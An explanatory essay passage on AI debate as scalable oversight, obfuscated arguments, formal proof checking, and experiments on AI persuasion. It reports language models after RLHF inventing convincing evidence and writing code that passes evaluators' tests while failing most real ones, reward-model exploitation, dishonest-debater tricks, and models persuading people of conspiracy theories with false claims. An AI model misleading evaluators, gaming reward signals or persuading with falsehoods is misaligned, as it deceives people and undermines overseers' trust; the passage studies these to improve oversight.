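In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei turned this remedy into a game. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing flaws in the other's statements. They aimed to use the game to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided.

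In one of their examples, Alice and Bob advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because a skilled opponent will raise the objection that matters most.

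Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, works by repeatedly halving the range. In a small version, Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She must say how many are in each half of the range. If she gives the true figure of 15 for the numbers below 50, she has to claim 11 for the rest, where there are only 10. Bob picks the upper half, Alice divides it again, and after at most seven rounds she is defending a claim about one number, such as that 91 is prime. The judge can check that 91 is 7 × 13 without counting any primes.

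Irving and his co-authors proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE. That class includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) calculates that the judge needs to inspect very little of a debate's transcript, even for complex tasks.

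The 2018 proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the lie. With real debaters, the method depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments.

### When neither side can find the flaw

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which people played both the debaters and the judges. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. One trick was to say something ambiguous and decide later what the statement meant. To prevent this, a new rule let the opponent question a copy of the debater who did not know how the debate had continued.

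They found no fix for one trick, the *obfuscated argument*. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal mistake that neither debater could locate.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. His opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but she can't tell which without finding a factor. She has the same problem each time he divides the ranges further. When the judge finally checks one small range, it will almost certainly contain no factor, so the debater's claim about it will be true.

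Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest side could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They worried more about their physics questions, on topics such as icebergs and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all of these questions that looked just like honest ones.

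In their recipe, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if his answer is wrong. He argues for the claim and then repeats the process. If his answer is wrong, about five of his first ten supporting claims will be false. With five false premises he can defend almost anything, even if he doesn't know which five are false.

A sincere person could follow this recipe without noticing. Someone who spends many years building a moral theory, choosing at each stage the plausible claim that fits it best, is doing much the same thing. The result could be an exploit that nobody designed, and even its author would be unable to point to the mistake.

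Refusing to believe long arguments doesn't solve the problem, because honest arguments grow long too. Barnes and Christiano started writing out honest arguments for two of their physics questions, and each had about 30 claims when it was less than half finished. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. If 30 independent claims are each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 74%.

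An expert may also know an answer from experience but be unable to give a layperson a short argument for it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument that people can check may be too long for an AI system even to write down.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can establish two kinds of argument: those small enough for random checks to find a flaw, and those robust enough to hold up unless they contain many flaws. They believed many important decisions cannot rest on either kind.

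A person can still reasonably reject an argument without finding its flaw. The honest debater in the RSA-2048 example has independent evidence, because the test for primes has already shown that the conclusion is false. In ethics, the nearest equivalent is a strong sense that a conclusion is monstrous, which is weaker evidence.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a game in which the critic no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true and how they depend on one another. Alice chooses one where she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She then splits that claim, and they continue until a human judges the last one directly. If Alice is right about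 the direction, she scores more the further off Bob was.

Suppose both players know that one step in the 1,000-step argument is wrong, but neither knows which. Alice divides the argument into ten parts of 100 steps. Bob says that exactly one part contains a mistake, with a 10% chance for each. Alice will probably choose a part that is fine. If she does, Bob's figure is off by only 10 percentage points. In the next round he spreads that 10% over ten smaller parts and is off by 1 point, then by 0.1 in the round after that, so Alice gains very little. Under the older rules Bob would probably have lost, because he could not say where the mistake was.

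A dishonest Bob could do the same thing to an honest Alice. Even if all 1,000 steps were correct, he could insist that one was wrong, and she could never show that he was off by much. The protocol cannot distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both arguments. To win, Alice needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly.

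Brown-Cohen and his co-authors measure this with a number, *ρ* (rho). Suppose each smaller claim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong. The argument is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion then has a probability of at most *ρ* × *ε* of changing. In a chain of 1,000 steps, *ρ* is 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error in each step can be enough to guarantee an error somewhere in the chain.

Now suppose that 600 of 900 studies find that a drug works, and someone claims that a majority do. About 150 of the 600 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so *ρ* is only 4, and each study would need a 25% chance of error.

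According to the theorem, if Alice is honest, has a stable argument and can answer every smaller claim, her expected reward is at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of rounds, whatever Bob does. If she sometimes gives wrong answers, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she gets right. He needs computing power comparable to hers, although the amount needed rises steeply with the number of smaller claims in each round. Alice therefore does best by answering nearly all questions correctly. The guarantee covers only her average reward, so she could still win with a wrong answer on a particular question.

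The first version of this proof defined stability in terms of the wrong kind of probability, so the main theorem failed. The July 2026 version corrects the definition, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit three of the paper's authors with the correction.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, then found a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her, when fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 must then be false claims, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she says that only 50 of the 99 support her, a single false claim could be enough to give her a majority. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

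With three rounds like the first example, Bob would catch a lie at least once in 64 attempts on average. About 190 attempts would give him a 95% chance of catching one, even though the full argument could contain almost a million claims at the lowest level. This guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does.

Li and his co-authors also proved a limit on testing an argument only by asking people about its lowest-level claims one at a time. To be right 95% of the time about the chain of 1,000 steps, whether or not it has a flaw, a checker must ask about at least 900 of those steps. A cleverer set of rules cannot reduce that number. To reduce it, someone would have to know more about where the flaw is, or replace the chain with an argument that doesn't depend on every step.

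### Does any of this depend on a refuted assumption?

Many results about what computers can check rest on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. A famous one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026. It said that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle in which each condition involves at most three variables, grows exponentially with the number of variables. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found slightly faster algorithms.

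The theorem about prover-estimator debate still holds, because it compares Bob's computing power with Alice's and doesn't assume that any particular problem is hard. The limit that Li and colleagues proved doesn't use the hypothesis either.

The new algorithms also give critics little practical help in finding flaws. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the running time is still close to exponential, and that most of the results built on the old hypothesis hold in a slightly weaker form under a hypothesis from 1990. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type would beat older ones only on puzzles with more than about 2^6000 variables, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

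### What the judge has to get right

The theorems about debate assume that the human judge evaluates the last small claim correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) relaxes this assumption for a person who questions a single AI system and may carry out a check wrongly. Its guarantee depends on how often the person makes such mistakes and how often a check passes a false claim.

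Occasional mistakes are manageable, since a second judge will usually notice what the first one missed. An error that every judge makes is much worse, because they would all accept the faulty step even if a perfect critic pointed to that exact step.

A debate can also mislead without a false statement. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that the framing of evidence can shape how a judge interprets it, even when every report is accurate and the verdict is correct. The philosophers who changed their answers when a description mentioned deaths instead of lives saved would be susceptible to such framing.

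### Experiments with human judges

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser argues for the wrong answer about half the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people about science-fiction stories that they could not read. The AI debaters had the text and could show the judges verified quotations from it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge contested factual claims about COVID-19. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones.

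In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technical topics that few of them knew well. About half started with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

The table shows how often the judges were right. The first study tested unaided judges separately, and the other two asked the same people before and after.

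| Topic | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen stories (2024) | 88%, against 60% unaided | 78%, against 60% unaided |
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 63.2% before, 70.1% after | 61.4% before, 60.0% after |
| Unfamiliar science and technology (2026) | 41.3% before, 57.6% after | 51.3% before, 48.8% after |

Debate helped in all three studies, but much less when the judges had their own beliefs and the debaters could not settle the question with a verified quotation. In the 2026 study, judges were only a little more accurate than a coin toss. Even the most confident quarter or so of judgements after a debate were right only 75% of the time.

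Rahman and colleagues found that about half of the judges who began with the right answer gave it up after a lone adviser argued for the wrong one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also tested AI systems without an opponent. The systems were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people were unsure. When people were already confident of the truth, arguing for a falsehood was less successful.

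Khan and colleagues found something similar with AI judges. As the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate if they heard both sides and less accurate if they heard only one. This is the best evidence in these experiments that more persuasive arguments can help judges find the truth when an opponent argues the other side, but a quotation could have settled many of the questions.

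The 2026 study also tested groups of judges. Combining the judges' separate votes after a debate, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges talk to one another after the debate did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When Carro and colleagues used AI judges instead of people, debate raised one model's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Another model's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but that drop could be due to chance.

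Stronger AI systems may be harder to judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight game. Debate worked best, but all four worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger. AI advisers might help judges more by cooperating than by competing. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), advisers who disagreed worked together to reduce their dispute to simple points that the judge could verify, which raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average.

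These debates were far too short to hide a mistake among 1,000 steps. In the 2026 study, each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The debates were also about factual questions whose answers the researchers knew, whereas nobody can measure a judge's accuracy on what makes a life worth living. The experiments therefore support debate as a defence against short exploits on factual questions, but they leave long moral arguments almost untested.

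### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a computer can check all 1,000 steps. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It checks every step regardless of the argument's clarity, the author's confidence or their reputation, so an exploit that depends on a reader skimming over a bad step will fail. Lean would have rejected Kempe's proof because he couldn't have justified making both of his colour swaps at once.

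In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. The agents proved that the equations can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. The proof has been checked with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, which Quanta Magazine reports gives mathematicians confidence that it is correct. People did not have to trust the agents or find an equally capable critic.

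Lean checks that the proof supports the formal statement, but people still have to read that statement and decide whether it means what they think it does. For example, if someone left out the requirement that the fluid start with a finite amount of energy, a short, uninteresting example would satisfy the statement, and Lean would still certify the proof. Experts can examine the statement and its definitions closely because they are usually much shorter than a long proof.

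Checking a proof does not settle what the theorem implies about the world. Scientific American notes that infinite speed is impossible in nature, so the proof shows that the equations sometimes stop describing real fluids. A reader who concluded that water in a pipe might suddenly reach infinite speed would be making a mistake that proof checkers do not test for.

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors suggest requiring formal proofs in Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument, where one wrong step invalidates the whole argument, and using prover-estimator debate for the parts that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

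Arguments about values fit neither category well. Many are chains in which every premise matters, so they are not stable, and their premises are not mathematical. A philosopher could still write one in Lean. If she derived the conclusion that only total happiness matters from five premises in 100 steps, Lean could confirm that each step follows. She would also have to use a single symbol for "happiness" throughout, which would expose an argument that relied on two meanings of the word.

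But Lean would accept whatever five premises she gave it. A reader would have to decide whether they are true and whether her symbol captures what people care about when they speak of happiness. If the reader wrongly accepted a premise, Lean's verification of the 100 steps might make the whole argument more convincing than it should be.

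## What happens when arguments are selected for being convincing?

Most arguments that reach a large audience have been selected over others for being convincing. People recommend the books that convinced them, and political campaigns drop messages that do badly in tests. This selection could favour good arguments, because soundness helps convince people, but it could also favour exploits. A simple model shows what the outcome depends on.

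### The best of a thousand arguments

Suppose an argument's convincingness is *C* = *T* + *E*, where *T* is its soundness and *E* is its appeal from anything else, such as a pleasant style. The average argument scores 0 on both. *T* has a standard deviation of 1 and *E* has a standard deviation of *s*, so arguments differ more in appeal than in soundness when *s* is above 1. Assume for now that *T* and *E* are independent and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

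An editor reads *n* arguments and publishes the most convincing one. Let *m* be the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The standard deviation of *C* is √(1 + *s*²), so the published argument's convincingness is *m*√(1 + *s*²) on average. Soundness accounts for a fraction 1/(1 + *s*²) of the variance of *C* and, on average, the same fraction of the published argument's convincingness, so that argument's expected soundness is *m*/√(1 + *s*²).

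For 1,000 arguments, *m* is about 3.24.

| *s* | Winner's expected soundness | Winner's expected appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.10 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 9.22 |

Even when *s* is 3, the editor's pick is sounder on average than a random argument, which has an expected soundness of 0. If the editor reads a million arguments, *m* is about 4.86 and the winner's expected soundness rises from 1.02 to 1.54. But its expected appeal rises to nearly 14, so readers would find it far more convincing than it deserves.

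The result is worse if appealing arguments tend to be less sound. This could easily happen, since a writer who ignores awkward facts can tell a neater story. In the model, choosing the most convincing argument does worse than choosing at random if the correlation between *T* and *E* is below −1/*s*. When *s* is 3, a correlation of −0.4 is low enough.

### When appeal has heavy tails

The tallest of a thousand adults is less than twice as tall as the average, but the richest may be a hundred times as rich. Statisticians call a distribution like that of wealth *heavy-tailed*, because extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. When two bell-shaped quantities add up to an extremely high total, both are usually high. But if one is heavy-tailed and the other is bell-shaped, an extremely high total usually comes from the heavy-tailed one alone, and the other is about average.

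An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the editor. Suppose *s* is 0.3 for ordinary arguments, but one argument in 10,000 is an exploit with an appeal of at least 10. Half of the exploits have an appeal above 20, a quarter above 40, and so on.

| Arguments read | Winner's expected soundness, no exploits | Winner's expected soundness, with exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
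| 100 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 4.2 | 0.0 |

Someone who tested only a few hundred arguments would hardly notice the exploits, but a search of 100,000 would almost certainly find one, and the most convincing argument would be no sounder than one picked at random. If all exploits were equally appealing, a very large search would begin to favour the sounder ones, because differences in soundness would determine which was most convincing. If their appeal has a heavy-tailed distribution, one exploit is usually so much more appealing than the rest that soundness doesn't affect which is selected.

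*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. The title refers to *Goodhart's law*: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an error, and someone accepts only options that score above a threshold, which they keep raising. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a much lighter one, the expected true value of the accepted options falls back to the average for all options. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising. Both results assume that error and true value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice.

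They were studying *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People rate a system's replies, a second program called a *reward model* learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the system so that its replies score highly. Developers usually also penalise the system for straying too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may not help if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, because the system can raise its average score enormously by giving a few extreme replies and otherwise behaving as before.

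They also examined the scores that two reward models gave to random strings and to text from a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, and a deliberate search for high-scoring text found only modest improvements. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but people may make different errors.

Whether exploits are heavy-tailed for people is an empirical question. An argument's effect on one person is limited, because nobody can be more than 100% convinced. But an argument that raised nearly everyone's confidence in a false claim from 5% to 95% would be much like the exploits in the table.

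### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a language model on human approval makes its wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. They could see the passage, but at roughly 3,700 words it was too long to read carefully in that time. In a second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases.

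The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers.

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the answers themselves. On the questions, the trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less often. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, and its mistake was easier to find.

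*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later reported serious problems with the experiment. During training, the software cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model never saw the passages, so it could not reward correct answers. When Chandna and colleagues gave the full passages to the reward model and a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

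They fixed only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators often cannot check long documents. But the original article did not mention this limit, and most developers would treat it as a bug. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches chatbots to mislead people.

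It is better evidence about what selection does when nothing rewards being right. The language model mostly had to guess, and the reward model could score arguments only on how good they sounded. In the selection model, this means *s* was very large. People who judge an argument about values may be in a similar position to the reward model, because they often have little besides the argument to go on.

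*RLHS* (2025) reports that people's ratings of an AI adviser at the end of a conversation often don't reflect how useful its advice turns out to be, and that training on those ratings makes the adviser less helpful to them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's replies got the top rating, a 48% increase. On one benchmark, the replies also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering* (using true statements to mislead).

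### What makes an AI system persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. The researchers compared the ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

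The most successful instruction was to give facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.

Overall, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. Hackenburg's team estimated that combining all the most effective methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for an average set-up, and raise the share of inaccurate claims from 16.0% to 29.7%.

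One test closely resembles the editor's choice. At each turn, an open model wrote 12 possible replies, and a reward model trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations picked the one it predicted would persuade the person most. According to the published version, this method added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

If soundness and appeal were independent and each followed a bell curve, choosing the most convincing reply should have made the replies sounder. Instead, accuracy fell slightly. Accuracy is only one part of soundness, but the fall suggests that whatever made replies appealing also tended to make them slightly less accurate. Perhaps the winning replies contained more claims, each made with less care.

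Choosing among 12 replies reveals little about the most persuasive replies a much larger search could find. *m* is about 1.6 for 12 draws and about 4.9 for a million, so if appeal followed a bell curve and the reward model's predictions stayed equally good, searching a million replies might add about 7 points instead of 2.3. The search could add much more if a few replies in a million were far more persuasive than the rest, but an experiment with 12 would probably never include one.

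### Have people found any outliers?

If very powerful exploits were easy to find, some people should already be using them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) searched for exceptional persuaders. They ran a tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against AI systems. They also recruited 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions.

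The tournament's best performers moved opinions by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for people chosen at random. The debaters moved them by 8.3 points, and the AI systems by about 13. People within each group differed little in skill, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.7 points, pooled across the groups. The best individual in the two experiments analysed person by person moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points.

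The researchers then invited the debaters back for eight hours of coaching, and 43 returned. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's opinion, and what the AI system would have written in their place. They had a cash incentive to copy anything that worked. Their average effect rose by only 1.0 point, an increase that could be due to chance.

These results are evidence against very powerful exploits that people can easily find, but much weaker evidence against rare ones. Each debater had a few dozen conversations about familiar policies, so using an extraordinarily convincing argument once would barely raise their average. A program that tests arguments on a simulated audience could search a far wider range of them, as other programs have done with pictures.

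Another possibility is that each person has a different weakness, so an AI system would have to know its listener to exploit it. The evidence for this is mixed. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had people debate either a human or GPT-4. As *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes, GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. Without that information, its lead could have been due to chance.

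In the much larger 2025 experiments, personal information added only 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, even though the researchers tried three ways of using it. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two experiments with appeals for donations. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in only one of them, and messages personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that studies disagree partly because they personalise in different ways, and cites an argument that personality and moral outlook matter more than age or party. So far, though, most of the persuasive power seems to come from arguments that work on people in general.

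### Arguing for the truth and against it

AI systems can change beliefs that seem very resistant to evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence over three rounds, while a control group talked to the model about something else.

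In the first experiment, belief on a scale from 0 to 100 fell 16.8 points more than in the control group, and in the second it fell 12.3 points more. After the first experiment's conversations, 27.4% of the treated believers rated their theory more likely false than true, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Even people who said the theory was extremely important to their worldview changed their minds somewhat. Scimex's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the system's claims as true and none as false.

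The AI system was arguing for the truth, so the experiment could not show whether a system arguing for a falsehood would have done as well. This limits the support the result seems to give to the view that better arguments win.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI system then argued for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

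| System | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the system was about equally effective at arguing for and against the theory. People also rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory, although 27% of its claims in the first experiment and 23% in the second were clearly false.

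Truth had some advantages that don't show up in the averages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. When the system told people it had misled them and corrected its claims, their belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. But that correction came immediately, from a source that knew which claims were false, and a society that had accepted an exploit would have nobody to provide one.

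Instructing the system to be accurate removed nearly two-thirds of the effect of arguing for a theory, partly because the system sometimes refused, or ended up arguing against the theory once it had to state accurate facts. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of ordinary GPT-4o's. It could still mislead with true statements, for example by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out their context. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments.

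In a fourth experiment, the researchers used newer systems and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 23, 21 and 16 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. About 41% of Claude's claims for the theories were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Claude was at least as persuasive as Grok and Gemini despite its lower share of false claims, but three systems are too few to establish a pattern.

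Participants in this experiment also wrote social media posts and rated how likely they were to share them. After hearing the case against a theory, the proportion willing to post in its favour fell by about 24 percentage points. After hearing the case for it, that proportion rose by less than 9 points with any system. People may be more careful about claims that could embarrass them in public. If so, an exploit could convince many people privately and still spread slowly, at least while its conclusion is unpopular.

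### How long do the effects last?

An exploit is less dangerous to a population if its effect wears off before anyone acts on it. Four groups of conversations differed greatly in how well their effects lasted.

| Conversation | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI against a conspiracy theory (2024) | 16.8 points | No significant decline after two months |
| GPT-4o on a political issue (2025) | About 9 points | 36–42% of it left after one month |
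| AI on a political issue (2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Humans on a political issue (2026) | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months, possibly chance |

The two figures for 2026 come from 2,782 people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again in September. The effects of the conspiracy conversations may have lasted better because those conversations addressed the evidence each person gave. People also keep hearing new arguments about politics, which could weaken the effect of a single conversation. The studies differ in too many ways to test either explanation.

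The effects on political opinions faded considerably, but this does not show that an exploit's effect would fade. Costello's team corrected participants' new false beliefs straight away, so they could not measure how long the beliefs would have lasted. Hackenburg's team found that the AI systems kept 14% of their effect and the human persuaders 5%, even though there was some reason to expect the AI systems' effects to fade especially fast, since people had little chance to think critically about such long and rapid messages.

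A few smaller studies have measured moral views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about 50 people talked to a chatbot that tried to shift their moral judgements in a chosen direction. Two weeks later, their judgements were still closer to the chatbot's position than after a neutral conversation. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used one chatbot that favoured moral rules and another that favoured good consequences. About 60 people per chatbot took part in the follow-up two weeks later. By then, the effect of the chatbot that favoured rules had partly faded, but the effect of the other had not faded measurably.

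An AI system can discuss moral questions with people without pushing them towards a conclusion. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested a reflective conversation with an AI on 400 people. The conversation made them more willing to admit that they might be wrong, and the effect was just as large after 14 days. If the effect lasts longer than that, it could make people less likely to treat a persuasive argument as conclusive.

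Two weeks is still very short compared with how long people can hold a moral belief. During a long reflection, a person could also hear the same argument again whenever its effect began to fade, either from an AI system or from anyone who had come to accept the argument. None of these studies repeated the conversation often enough to show whether the effects would build up or level off with repetition.

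### More information, or more than anyone can check?

The persuasion experiments have two plausible interpretations. AI systems may persuade people mainly by giving them relevant information. This should favour the truth wherever people check claims, because there is usually more good evidence for true conclusions. Or they may persuade people by making more claims than anyone can check, in which case the truth has no special advantage.

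The conspiracy experiments best support the first reading. Restricting the system to accurate arguments made it much less persuasive when it argued for the theories, but it stayed about as persuasive when it argued against them. In Hackenburg's 2025 experiments, a model told to make up information was no more persuasive than one told to use facts. But telling the model to make up information raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying makes a model more persuasive.

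The 2026 contest with human experts supports the second reading. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so a listener who did nothing but check claims would have had about 23 seconds for each. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Listeners were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of the claims were false (correlation 0.05).

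When the researchers slowed the AI system down and limited its messages to the length of a debater's, it made about 12 claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Its usual advantage therefore seems to come mostly from speed and volume rather than subtle insight into how people think.

Hackenburg and colleagues list three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little support. A longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener. Listeners may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

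If the third explanation is right, the number of claims is a cue that AI systems can exaggerate. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. Across the groups, persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 10 claims to 20 had about as much effect as going from 20 to 40. Each extra claim added less, but persuasiveness had not begun to fall at 37 claims. This looks more like an animal's response to a louder sound than like the gull chicks' response to a thicker rod. The experiment could not separate the three explanations, and under the first two, more claims would persuade people even if nobody used their number as a cue.

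Both readings can be partly right. People respond to information but rarely check it during a conversation. Whether this favors true claims depends on who checks the information afterwards and what they can find out. Participants in a long reflection would have far more than 23 seconds per claim, and they could hear an opponent, which helped judges in the debates between AI systems.

Paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, would be harder to remove than false statistics or invented quotations, because a fact-checker can approve every sentence of an argument that leaves out the most important consideration. Historians and engineers can supply what a conspiracy theory leaves out. But when an argument is about what makes a life go well, people may disagree about which considerations are important, so they may also disagree about whether anything is missing.

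## Does diversity protect a population from a shared blind spot?

People with different backgrounds seem more likely than people who all think alike to notice when an argument about values leaves out something important. This is a reason to expect a large and varied population to be hard to fool, but it applies only to mistakes that some members can see. A *shared blind spot* is a kind of error that all or nearly all members of a population fail to notice, and adding more people of the same kind doesn't help the population notice it.

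### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. He considered a vote between two answers, one of them correct, in which each voter has the same chance of being right, above 50%. The votes are independent, so learning that one voter is right doesn't change the chance that another is. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to choose the correct answer, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

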